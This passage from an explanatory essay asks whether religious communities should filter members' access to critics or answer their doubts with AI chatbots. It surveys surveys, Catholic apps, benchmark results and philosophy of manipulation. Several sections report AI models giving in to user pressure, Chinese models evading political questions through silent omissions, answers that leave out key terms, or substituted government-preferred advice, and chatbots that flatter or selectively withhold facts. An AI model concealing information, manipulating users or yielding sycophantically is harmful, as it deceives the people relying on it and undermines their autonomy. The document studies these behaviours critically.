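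If Downey's association were entirely causal, keeping a typical believer offline would raise her chance of staying religious by about seven percentage points. That is well below the 35-point gap between Americans from the most and least religious homes. It is also an average over people who mostly weren't looking for criticism of their religion, and the students in Beijing who got a free VPN showed that people don't necessarily read material they can access. The effect could be much larger for a member like Hans Mattsson, who is already looking.

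### Filtered phones

Ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel have tried something close to the blocking in Shlegeris's scenario. Since the mid-2000s, rabbinical committees have certified "kosher" phones. The strictest only make calls, while others allow approved apps or filtered websites. Some schools expect parents to own no other kind of phone. Comparing families with and without these phones would be a poor test of whether blocking keeps people in the belief, because a couple who buy an ordinary smartphone may already be drifting away from the community.

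Most recruits from ultra-Orthodox families had already left ultra-Orthodox life before they enlisted, according to surveys of 663 former servicemen reported in the Jerusalem Post. Out for Change, an organisation that helps people leave, ran the surveys. Many Israelis make a similar mistake about cause, believing that the army leads these men to give up their way of life. The men were recalling the order of events years later, but the example shows how an apparent cause of leaving can be a result of it, and the same could be true of getting an unfiltered phone.

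Trends over time don't settle the matter either. People born in the 1970s have the lowest rates of leaving, and the rate is rising among those born between 1993 and 1997, who were among the first to grow up with kosher phones. The phones haven't stopped the rise, although it might have been steeper without them. The Israel Democracy Institute associates the low rates with a period of political and economic strength that ended when the government cut subsidies sharply in 2003. The generation that grew up with the internet therefore also had less state support, and the effects of the two can't be separated using these figures.

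### When people answer doubts

Observational evidence on answering doubts has the same weakness, since communities that welcome questions also tend to be more pleasant places to grow up. In a survey of Americans by Alper and colleagues, 34% of those who had stayed Protestant said their parents had talked about religion very or extremely often, compared with 20% of those who grew up Protestant and now have no religion. Excluding people who joined another religion, these figures and the overall rates of staying and leaving suggest that roughly 84% of those whose parents talked about religion that often stayed Protestant, compared with 72% of the rest.

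But parents who talk about religion also take their children to church more often, and they may talk without answering questions. The same survey found that 72% of those who stayed remembered their childhood experience of religion as mostly positive, compared with 29% of those who now have no religion. Alper and colleagues warn that people who leave may remember that experience more negatively afterward.

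The Fuller Youth Institute, part of an evangelical seminary in California, asked more directly about doubt in a survey of college students who had belonged to church youth groups. It reported that those who had felt free to express their doubts tended to have a stronger faith, and that many who doubted had kept it to themselves. The link between expressing doubts and stronger faith fits McGuire's theory that practice in dealing with objections protects a belief, but confident students may also find it easier to admit a doubt than students who suspect that it will end their faith. Students who are allowed to voice doubts also don't necessarily get good answers. The benefit could come from having an adult listen kindly, in which case an AI's arguments might not reproduce it.

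From 2013, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published the Gospel Topics essays on its website to give members answers about difficult parts of its history and doctrine. One essay acknowledged that Joseph Smith had practised polygamy, a subject Mattsson had found it hard to get anyone in authority to discuss.

Pew's surveys don't show that frank answers quickly improved retention. The share of people raised as Latter-day Saints who still identified with the church fell from 64% in 2014 to 54% in 2023–24. Over the same period, Catholic retention fell only from 59% to 57%, and retention among Jews, Muslims and Hindus hardly changed. So something affected Latter-day Saints in particular, but it may not have been the essays. Critics reached members online regardless of what the church published, and the figures for Latter-day Saints are less certain because the group is small. Some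 members may have stayed because of the essays, while others may have learned of Smith's wives from them, which is the extra exposure that k stands for in the retention model. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask members what they knew before reading an essay and follow them afterward.

The essays also say the same thing to everyone, whereas Saudi Arabia's Sakinah campaign came closer to answering people individually. It began in the early 2000s with backing from the religious affairs ministry. Its volunteers, many trained in Islamic studies, went into online forums to argue with people who sympathised with violent extremists. They disputed the extremists' use of religious texts, often in private conversations. They aimed to bring people back to the religion as the state's clerics taught it, much as a church might try to win back a member who has been reading its critics.

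Saudi officials have credited the campaign with changing the minds of hundreds of people. That total means little without knowing how many people the volunteers talked to, how anyone established that a mind had changed, and how many would have changed anyway. In an invented example, if 300 of 1,000 people renounce extremism after talking to a volunteer, but 250 of a similar 1,000 do so without any conversation, the campaign could claim 300 successes when it had caused 50. Sympathisers in a country that imprisons extremists also have good reason to say that they have changed their minds. And because Saudi Arabia blocks many websites, the campaign's results can't show how well answering works without censorship. The campaign does show that a state with a national filter still saw a need for people who could argue against extremism.

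### Why people say they left

Both methods assume that people leave because they stop believing, or because they meet an objection that nobody has dealt with. Alper and colleagues asked people who had left their childhood religion how important various reasons had been. The table groups the answers of former Protestants, who could choose as many reasons as they liked.

| Kind of reason | Share calling it extremely or very important |
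|---|---|
| **Belief** | Stopped believing the teachings (45%) |
| **Fading interest** | Gradually drifted away (40%); religion wasn't important in their life (38%) |
| **Moral objections** | Teaching on social and political issues (33%); scandals involving leaders (27%); treatment of women (25%) |
| **Unmet needs** | Spiritual needs (22%); dissatisfaction with the congregation (14%) |
| **Life events** | Marriage to someone of another religion (9%); a move (7%) |

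Loss of belief is the most common reason people give for leaving a religion, but across all religions just 46% call it important. Among those who now have no religion, 51% do. People who joined another religion more often say they felt called to it (48%) or that their old one didn't meet their spiritual needs (45%).

These survey answers allow a rough estimate of the most that answering doubts could raise retention. About 35% of Americans raised in a religion have left it, and 46% of those call loss of belief an important reason, which is 16% of everyone raised in a religion. If perfect answers had kept all of that 16%, retention would have risen from 65% to 81%, and keeping half would have raised it to 73%. The true gain could be smaller, since many people who stopped believing had other reasons to leave, or larger, since some who say they drifted away may have begun with a question that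 nobody took seriously.

People's own explanations for leaving a religion are not always reliable. Some may have left for social reasons, lost their belief later, and then remembered the loss of belief as the cause. The results also depend on who answers. LeCount (2017), in *Leaving Religion*, collected 610 online survey responses and interviewed 17 people, and lists logic and religious rules among the main reasons for leaving. People who volunteer for such a study have probably thought about leaving more than those who simply stopped going.

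Intellectual doubt seems to matter even less among the ultra-Orthodox. *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* (Tercatin) reports an Out for Change survey in which two thirds of former members described themselves as observant or traditional, and the article's headline calls leaving "not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle." Even if a chatbot could prove that Judaism is true, a man who already believes this but wants a different job and a different school for his children would learn nothing new.

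Moral objections are harder to classify. Blocking can hide a scandal in another city from a member, but not one in her own congregation. An AI can explain why only men may lead worship, which may help a member who has misunderstood the reason but won't help much if she understands it and thinks it unjust. The community would then have to change its practice or persuade her to accept a different view of justice, which is harder than rebutting a claim about history. Drifting is also difficult, because a person who has lost interest may never open the chatbot.

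Most people who leave also do so young. In Pew's survey, 85% of those who had switched religion did so by age 30. Of those who went from a religion to none, 53% left before they were 18, when most still lived with the people who had raised them in that religion.

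## Chatbots built by religious groups and by states

Saudi Arabia's Sakinah volunteers had to answer people one conversation at a time, but a chatbot can hold many conversations at once. Since 2023, Catholic organisations have offered chatbots that explain and defend the faith. China requires companies to keep their chatbots within political limits.

### Two Catholic chatbots

Magisterium AI, made by the technology company Longbeard, takes its name from the Latin term for the church's authority to teach. Its "About" page, which Patheos' *I Asked Magisterium AI Some Hot Button Catholic Questions…* (2023) quotes, promised help at any hour and said that the AI referred to more than 6,000 church documents. In 2024 it drew on over 5,700 documents of official teaching and 2,300 works of Catholic theology and philosophy, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*, an article on the US bishops' website.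 By July 2025 the collection had grown to 27,000 documents, which were its only sources, as The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported. (A language model needs far more text than that to learn to write, so these are probably the documents it looks things up in.)

An AI that consults only Catholic sources can still raise objections. Thomas Aquinas, the church's most influential medieval theologian, opened each article of his *Summa Theologiae* with arguments against his own position. If the AI followed his example, it would give the two-sided answers that protected beliefs best in McGuire's experiments, but it would present critics only as Catholic writers describe them. A critic in Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* also complains that the AI seems to favour some church documents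 and ignore others. A member who trusted it could not easily tell which documents were missing.

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, a lay organisation that defends the faith by argument, launched "Father Justin", an app that it said would give "faithful and educational answers" to people exploring Catholicism. The app showed a priest, and within a day the organisation had decided to remove his title. America (2024), a Jesuit magazine, reported that people on social media had objected to some of his answers. Many also disliked the idea of an AI priest. Catholic Answers' *Just Justin for Now* explained that the organisation had chosen a priest to convey knowledge and authority, and promised a lay character instead. Its president told OSV News, in a report that Franciscan Media published, that the organisation was no less determined to use AI to defend and spread the faith.

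People soon challenged Justin on doctrine, but many of them had no doubts to settle. In Freethought Blogs' *Let's chat with Justin, the Catholic apologist AI* (2024), an atheist tried common arguments against religion on it. In The Lamp's *Electric Priest*, a writer who talked to Father Justin for about two hours says that he, like most of its users, was more interested in testing its limits than in learning about Catholicism. Such tests can reveal a chatbot's mistakes, but not whether its answers would satisfy a Catholic who is losing her faith. She would also have had to say her doubt aloud, because the original app accepted only spoken questions.

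Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 monthly users in 2025. *What is Catholic AI?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, mentions users in 165 countries. The company's figures don't separate doubters from other users. Its "About" page also invited people to use the AI for research or to save time, so the total probably includes students and priests preparing sermons. Even if all 100,000 were Catholics with doubts, they would make up less than one in ten thousand of the world's Catholics.

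### Doubts that nobody else hears

Some people prefer to ask a machine because no other person will know. Brian Green, a technology ethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Catholic AI app Promises Answers for the Faithful. Can it succeed?*, says that some people feel very uncomfortable discussing existential questions with another person, and that some have had bad experiences. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found that people in Reddit discussions valued being able to talk to chatbots anonymously, at any time and without judgement, including about moral and spiritual questions. The paper also lists the possible replacement of spiritual authorities as a risk.

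One writer similarly feared that people now type at midnight the questions they once took to a pastor. Sanders replied to a similar concern after a critic called on Catholics to delete Magisterium AI. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* reports that he said the AI has no teaching authority, and that people encounter the truth later, when they take what they have found into prayer, conversation or communal life. That may be true of people who already have a parish and friends to talk to, but a member who used the chatbot to avoid such a conversation may never have it.

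Chatbots can also leave religious leaders knowing less about their members' doubts. A priest who hears the same question from five parishioners knows that a teaching is causing trouble, but he won't find out if all five ask a chatbot instead. The chatbot's maker could send him monthly counts of the questions on each topic, without names or transcripts. In a small congregation, though, even a count might reveal who asked.

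### Testing whether AI advice fits a believer's faith

Most believers who consult an AI probably use a general one such as ChatGPT. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models give advice that fits the user's religion. They used AI to draft 555 dilemmas from the respected texts of eight traditions: Sunni Islam, Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism, Catholic, Protestant and Eastern Christianity, and Western secular philosophy. In each dilemma, someone asks for advice about a personal decision, never about whether a doctrine is true, so the test covers moral counsel but not the doubts that a community's AI would have to answer. No believers took part, so the test measures only what the models write.

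Five models answered each dilemma under three conditions. In the first, the model didn't know the user's religion. In the second, it read one line identifying the user as, for example, a practising Catholic who wanted to live by their faith. In the third, it received a one-page guide to good counsel in that tradition. After the first answer, the user tried to get the one they wanted through one of six tactics, such as insisting, flattering the model or asking it to leave religion out.

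Two AI judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the first answer and then the whole conversation. A score of +1 meant advice that a wise companion from the user's tradition would endorse, and −1 meant advice against that tradition. For each dilemma, they had notes citing the relevant texts and describing faithful advice. The judges didn't know which condition the model had been in.

In one conversation, a Catholic had to make medical decisions for a father who was dying of cancer, and both siblings favoured assisted dying. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had information that the user was Catholic, replied that the church could not approve of intentionally causing death, described palliative care as a compassionate alternative and suggested calling a priest. One judge gave this answer +1. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, the model worked through a secular checklist and concluded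 that the father's own choice would carry great weight if he was competent and under no pressure. The score fell to −1. The judges measured only whether the advice agreed with Catholic teaching, and many people would prefer the second answer.

The table gives each model's average score after the user pushed back, and how much its score changed between the first answer and the end.

| Model | Religion unknown | Religion stated | With guide | Change under pressure, religion stated | Change under pressure, with guide |
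|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Inkling** | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.88 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.91 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.37 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

Stating the religion roughly doubled the share of first answers that the judges considered correct, but under pressure the models partly retracted about one in six of those answers. With the guide, three of the models retracted almost nothing. Kadous and colleagues also compared how the same model handled the same dilemma with the one-line description and with the guide when the user asked it to leave religion out. In 424 pairs of conversations, the model gave way with the description but not with the guide, while the reverse happened in only 54.

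The models gave in most when users insisted that they were being judged and that everyone else thought it was fine. They mostly held firm when the user misquoted a religious teaching. If models respond to doctrinal questions in the same way, a chatbot might correct a false claim about scripture more reliably than it would resist pressure from an upset member.

The models' scores also differed between religions. When the models didn't know the user's religion, they averaged 0.45 on Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but −0.03 on Catholicism and Sunni Islam. Kadous and colleagues conclude that the advice to Catholics and Sunni Muslims went against their religion on balance, but the average is too close to zero to establish that. With the guide, the average for these two religions rose to 0.71.

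Kadous and colleagues attribute low scores to models answering like secular therapists by default, presenting religious duties as options and guilt as something to relieve. In one example, a Muslim planned to miss the Friday congregational prayer because of a regular work meeting. Inkling correctly explained that the prayer was an obligation, then told him that only he could decide whether missing it was acceptable. The explanation fits such examples, but it comes from the researchers' own reading of low-scoring conversations, and nobody has tested it separately.

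### What the guide does and doesn't prove

The results with the guide look encouraging for a community that wants its own chatbot, but the test favors the guide because the judges also read it when scoring. A high score therefore partly means that a model can follow a page of instructions. No human scored the conversations, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored its own answers as well as those of the other models. The second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, which makes the self-scoring less of a problem.

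None of the pressure in the test was a good reason to change the advice, so holding firm always counted as a success. But a member with doubts may have a good reason. If she points out that a document contradicts what the chatbot has just said, holding firm would mean ignoring the evidence. To test a chatbot properly, researchers would have to mix sound objections with weak ones and check whether it treated them differently.

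A guide may also lose its effect in a long conversation. Kadous and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which a guide's effect weakened as more unrelated text, up to 12,000 tokens (very roughly 9,000 words), separated it from the dilemma. The effect of training a model to give such advice faded about half as fast. A community that wants members to talk to its chatbot for months might therefore need to train a model or keep repeating the guide.

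Protestants posed a different difficulty, because they share a Bible but have no common standard for reading it. Kadous and colleagues first wrote one guide for six Protestant families. Scores with that guide ranged from 0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas to 0.32 on Methodist ones, because it resembled some denominations more than others. The researchers then compared the advice seven Protestant traditions would give on 50 ordinary pastoral questions. The advice was the same on 78% of them, and the final test uses 36 of those. A chatbot can't defend a community's position until somebody has decided what that position is, so in a divided church the people who write the guide would be settling arguments that the members haven't.

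### Uneven advice about changing religion

General models also differ in how they respond to people who are thinking of changing religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that the user had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. The prompts covered all 182 possible moves between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Its ratings closely matched those of six people who rated a sample of 28 replies.

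For Israelsen and colleagues, an even-handed model encourages people to leave a religion as much as it encourages others to join it. None of the 20 models did this for every group. On average, the models favoured joining over leaving most strongly for Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and favoured leaving most strongly for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for the Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower.

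Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about the group's failed prophecies and the severe psychological strain of leaving it. Llama 4 Maverick advised a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to explore their doubts through prayer, scripture and talks with spiritual leaders. A general-purpose AI can thus answer doubts on behalf of one religion and criticize another from outside, without instructions from any church.

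Israelsen and colleagues don't call all of this bias. Some religions don't seek converts, and others demand much more of their members, so advice that treated them all alike could be bad. Interviews with former Witnesses do describe lasting harm. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, while the others tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed. The study used a single message with no earlier conversation, and Israelsen and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how such advice affects people's decisions.

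Kadous and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2026 on what models leave out. Wingate and colleagues found that when models answered ethical questions where religion might be relevant, they mentioned it less often than a representative sample of American adults expected. Karr and colleagues found that, on Catholic topics, models reduced distinct theological claims to general perspectives.

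### The case for a community's own chatbot

These results give religious groups a reason to build their own systems. If the default advice already follows a secular outlook, leaders can present a religious chatbot as restoring balance. Kadous and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations concerned with religion and AI, built such a system in a companion project by training an open model to give more faithful advice. On a separate set of questions that didn't mention religion, the share of the model's answers that dealt meaningfully with religion rose from 1% to 30%.

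But the case for a separate chatbot is weaker than the case that general models have a problem. Averaged over the five models, 56% of the improvement in *FaithfulBench* came from the line stating the user's religion, which any member can type into an ordinary chatbot. The findings on Catholicism are also mixed. General models were unusually willing to encourage people to become Catholic, yet they often advised Catholics against church teaching when they didn't know the user's religion. And neither study shows that believers who follow a general model's advice become more likely to leave the religion.

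A community that builds its own chatbot usually starts from another company's model, and the choice of model can matter more than the instructions the community gives it. Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download and run, scored lower with the guide than Claude Sonnet 5 or Inkling did without knowing the user's religion. A model may also carry political restrictions from its developer's country.

### Refusals and evasions in Chinese models

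China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) collected 646 topics on which the authorities had suppressed articles. In February and March 2025, they asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to comment on each topic in Chinese. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the reasoning with the answers.

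On 12 topics (1.9%), the model returned an error message or nothing. On another 72 (11.1%), its reasoning addressed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened on any of 20 harmless comparison topics. The model was most likely to fail on questions about the legal system, politics and history.

An answer that stayed on topic could still leave things out. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write an answer to compare with R1's. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "fact" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. R1 more often used words common in the Communist Party's newspaper, such as "innovation" and "enhance". This is weak evidence of propaganda, since many other writers use those words too. The comparison could also have missed some omissions, because V3 comes from the same company and may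 avoid the same things.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused openly when asked in English.

| Models developed in | Request about China | Same request about a foreign democracy | Same request about a fictional place |
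|---|---|---|---|
| **China** (4 models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| **United States** (4 models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people (59.7%) than when it only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. The requests closest to a member's private doubts were those that criticised the government without organising anyone, and the models refused 42% of these. They weren't confusing criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone. (The fourth sometimes refused to classify them.)

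American models were also more likely to refuse requests about China, so such a refusal doesn't prove that a state controls the model. Liu and colleagues argue that general caution can't explain the Chinese models' behaviour. But they can't tell whether that behaviour comes from developers avoiding risk under unclear rules, from safety training aimed at other harms, or from the text the models learned from.

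A chatbot can censor a request and answer it in the same reply. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help to a user who wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it withheld that help and recommended official channels. Unlike a website filter, which only blocks content, Kimi replaced the requested help with the government's preferred alternative. A religious chatbot could do the same by declining to summarise a critic's book and recommending one from the church.

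### What a refusal gives away

In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, people think worse of the censor when they hear nothing, which suggests why a government might prefer such a reply to a refusal. DeepSeek's error message, "Content Exists Risk", makes it fairly clear to the user that the subject is sensitive. An answer about something else is less revealing, because she may think the AI misunderstood her. An answer that stays on topic but leaves out the most damaging facts gives her the least reason to suspect anything, unless she already knows those facts.

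DeepSeek failed to answer or changed the subject on 84 topics, but only 12 of these (14%) produced an error or a blank. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded political requests without openly refusing in 23% of their answers when asked in Chinese, but in only 2% when asked in English. The coding of the Chinese answers is provisional. An auditor who counted only refusals in English would miss most of this evasion. Outsiders can sometimes find and count deleted posts, but only the person who asked sees when a chatbot withholds an answer.

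In the retention model, a concealed omission should keep r, the extra harm an objection does when it gets past a filter, close to 1 as long as members don't notice the omission. But they may still discover it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained the words missing from its answers, so a user who read the reasoning could see what the model had left out. Users can also ask a second chatbot the same question, which takes a minute for a Catholic in most countries but is harder behind China's firewall.

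A church's chatbot could avoid both refusing to answer and concealing information by telling a member that it speaks for the church, naming the historians who disagree and suggesting that she talk to a priest. She would then know that she was getting one side and where to find the other. The church would give up some control over what she reads, but she would have less reason to feel deceived later.

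### From users to believers

None of these audits measured what users came to believe. Qiu and colleagues leave the persuasive effect of slanted answers to later research. A perfect score on *FaithfulBench* would mean only that the benchmark's judges approved of a model's advice. Makers' figures for monthly users don't measure belief either, because they count anyone who used the chatbot that month, including people who then left the church.

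A chatbot's maker could learn more by offering it to a randomly chosen half of a group of interested parishes, then asking members of all the parishes about their beliefs a year later. The survey would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot or stopped attending, since the maker most needs to know about them. The chatbot's logs would be much harder to interpret. If questions about one doctrine doubled, more members might have begun to doubt it, or members might have begun to trust the chatbot with doubts they already had.

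## Whether one-sided answering respects autonomy more than blocking

The method that keeps the most members in a belief could still wrong them. Autonomy is a person's capacity to make up her own mind and live accordingly. In the Kantian tradition, force and deception are the two basic ways of violating it. A filter resembles force and a slanted answer resembles deception, so a community that replaces its filter with a chatbot that gives slanted answers doesn't necessarily respect its members more.

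### The case for answering

T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) starts with people who see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They can take an expert's word if they have their own reasons to think the expert reliable. But they couldn't accept a government that bans speech because it might give them false beliefs, or because it might persuade them that some harmful act is worth doing. Either ban would take away a judgement they see as theirs to make.

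The legal scholar David Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, defends a similar rule, the persuasion principle. Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains it as the idea that governments may not restrict speech for fear that it will persuade people to do harm. Strauss thinks such suppression is wrong for some of the same reasons that lying is. A liar controls the material his victim reasons with so that her reasoning serves his ends, and a censor does the same by taking some of that material away.

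A church official ordered Hans Mattsson not to discuss the church's history, even with his wife, and so decided for her what she should hear. The historians whom the church later sent gave him reasons, which he was free to find poor. A one-sided chatbot has the same advantage over a filter, because a member can check its answer, show it to a friend and reject it. The community has to accept that it may fail to persuade the member.

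Answering can also help a member work out what she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that people need free speech to develop as thinkers, because they often have to put an idea into words and talk it over before they can judge it. Someone who is afraid to mention a doubt to her family can do this with a chatbot, even a partisan one. But Shiffrin also stresses sincere communication, in which people tell each other what they really think, and an AI instructed to defend a position doesn't offer that.

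Scanlon and Strauss were writing about governments, so their arguments apply directly to China's firewall but less directly to a church, which has no police and whose members can sometimes leave. Strauss admits that the persuasion principle is biased because it covers only wrongs by the government, leaving too little weight for comparable wrongs by private parties. A church that can separate a member from her parents may well have more influence over what she reads than her government does.

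In his *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon later called his theory mistaken in important respects, though he still preferred theories based on autonomy to those based on democracy. He had come to think that restrictions on speech should depend on how they affect people's various interests as speakers and listeners. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on the older argument in a paper on tolerance, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. Scanlon's later view doesn't automatically favour answering over blocking, because a year of slanted answers might harm a member's interests far more than blocking one dishonest pamphlet would.

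Even theories of free speech based on autonomy support answering doubts only if the answers are honest. *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) points out that these theories tend to support restrictions on deception. Someone who opposes censoring a critic because it violates autonomy therefore also has a reason not to deceive a member who asks about that critic.

### Hearing objections from one's own teachers

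In 1859, John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, asked what people lose when nobody challenges a belief, even if the belief is true. His answer was that they stop understanding it. In religion, morals and politics, he thought, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in explaining away whatever seems to favour a rival one. Someone who has never felt the force of the rival opinion can't tell whether the explanation works. (He made an exception for geometry, where there is nothing to be said on the other side.)

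A chatbot that states each objection and then refutes it probably doesn't meet this demand, since Mill rejects the same arrangement among humans. He writes that it isn't enough to hear opponents' arguments from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and along with their refutations. The learner has to hear them "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can.

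Mill describes how the Catholic Church of his time let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission that was hard to get. He thought this gave the clergy more mental culture without more mental freedom, and that it could train a clever courtroom advocate but never a large and liberal mind. In a community with its own chatbot, the AI takes over the clergy's role of reading the critics and gives members the refutations.

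But Mill might have welcomed another use of the same technology. A community could tell its AI to argue a critic's case for an hour and have the member defend the belief. Mill regretted that teachers had abandoned devices such as Socratic dialogue, and he wanted something that would press the difficulties of a question on a learner the way an opponent eager to convert him would. Where no real opponents exist, he says, people should imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He would probably still have worried about who sets the rules. He thought medieval disputations, which made students argue both sides, had an incurable defect because they took their premises from authority. An AI that plays the critic but may never question scripture would have the same defect.

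Mill's standard is too demanding as a requirement for autonomy. Mill himself estimated that 99 in 100 educated people have never put themselves in their opponents' position. Nobody has time to hear out sincere Hindus, Mormons and atheists on every question that divides them. If autonomy required this, hardly anyone would hold a religious view autonomously, whether inside or outside a strict community. Mill is also concerned mainly with how well people understand their beliefs, but a person can understand her religion poorly and still decide for herself to practise it.

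His argument also doesn't show that answering is worse than blocking, because a member who hears only her teachers' version of an objection still hears more of it than a member behind a filter. Answering would be worse only if it harmed her in some way that a filter does not.

### How true answers can manipulate

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes two people, Anna and Bob, who are discussing abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her strongly pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she deliberately leaves them out. Everything she does tell him is true. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

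1. The persuader wants someone to believe a claim.
2. She sincerely thinks that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

A community's chatbot can easily meet the first four. Strengthening a belief that the listener already holds counts as persuasion, and Breakey thinks manipulation is easier in that case because the conversation seems friendly. The AI's training data includes the critics' arguments. Nobody can say whether the AI sincerely believes anything, but the leaders who wrote its instructions may. So the verdict depends mostly on what the member expects. She has good reason to expect omissions from an app that carries her church's name and is labeled as arguing for its teaching,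 but not from a "Bible study helper" with no named sponsor.

Breakey allows some excuses for leaving things out, and personalization removes two of them. A speaker who has only ten minutes may cover only the points she considers most important. That excuse no longer holds in long or repeated conversations, and a chatbot can talk to a member every night for years. An author writing for the general public is also excused because she can't address every reader's particular worry, but a chatbot is writing for one reader, who has just told it what worries her.

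The chatbot can't hide an objection that a member raises herself, but it can withhold related facts she hasn't heard yet. In the retention model, k represents the loss from telling her those facts, which gives the community a reason to withhold them. On Breakey's view, withholding them because they might shake her belief can wrong her. The community's interest in retention and the member's interest in autonomy therefore conflict most sharply over what the chatbot volunteers.

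Breakey gives three reasons why rational manipulation is wrong. First, the listener hasn't agreed to it, and most people would want to judge on all the evidence they consider relevant. Second, the persuader treats the listener's reasoning as a fault to work around. Third, it weakens the listener's control over his own life, because decisions he bases on the resulting belief are partly the persuader's. Breakey also proposes a quick "sunlight test", under which a method fails if it works only while the listener doesn't know about it.

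Experiments on disclosure give a rough idea of how chatbots would do on this test. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people that a chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, its effect fell by half. The remaining effect passes the test in a sense, since it persisted even though people knew about the instructions. It is harder to defend the part that disappeared, although some participants may have become more sceptical than the chatbot's arguments deserved.

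Leaders might reply that the omitted facts would mislead members. The philosopher Stephen John argues similarly about climate science that experts have reason to hide some ordinary scientific practice, because lay people idealise how scientists work and a frank account can make them doubt well-founded results. A church could say the same about members who imagine that a prophet never made mistakes. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments for producing good results. Hiding the facts also leaves the naive picture in place, so they can cause the same doubts when they come out. A church that taught its members early on that prophets can err would have less to hide.

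Breakey concedes that very rare, urgent and serious cases might justify manipulation. Many religious leaders think eternal salvation depends on belief, which would make nearly every doubt a serious case. But leaders of religions that contradict each other can say this with equal sincerity, and if they could all claim the exception, almost nothing would be left of the rule against manipulation.

### Playing on weaknesses

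Other philosophers define manipulation differently, and whether a chatbot counts as manipulative depends on the definition. Robert Noggle defines it as an attempt to push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards that the manipulator himself thinks should govern them. By this definition, an elder who uses a bad argument that he sincerely considers good isn't manipulating anyone, but he is if he frightens a member with something he knows is irrelevant to the question. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, so someone can manipulate others even if he is sincere.

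Suppose a member tells her community's chatbot that her divorce has left her lonely, and two months later asks it whether one of the founder's prophecies failed. The chatbot replies by dwelling on how kind her congregation has been since the divorce, which responds to her loneliness but has nothing to do with the prophecy. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, this reply is manipulative if she can't see why the chatbot brought up that kindness. On Noggle's account, whether it is manipulative depends on whether the chatbot's designers think such kindness is evidence for the prophecy. Breakey's definition doesn't cover the reply, because the chatbot may not have withheld any fact, though he doesn't claim that everything outside his definition is acceptable.

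Another account treats manipulation as influence that isn't guided by good reasons. Any chatbot trained on which replies keep people in the faith would be manipulative by this definition, because its training would favor bad arguments whenever they worked better than good ones. This would be true even if a member received only sound answers for a month, since those answers would have been selected for keeping members, not for being sound.

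In the persuasion experiments, the chatbots seemed to persuade people mainly by giving them information, not by finding their weak points. This offers some reassurance about tailoring, but the participants hadn't confided in the chatbot for a year, as users of a personalized AI might have.

Flattery may be a greater concern. Sharma and colleagues looked for ways Claude might distort users' beliefs and found that the most common was agreeing with them. A chatbot that defends a believer's own faith agrees with her by design.

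Manipulation is also harder to detect than a block. A member who runs into a filter can complain or look for a way round it, but a member who gets a smooth, incomplete answer sees no reason to do either. In this respect, a slanted answer can violate autonomy more than a filter does.

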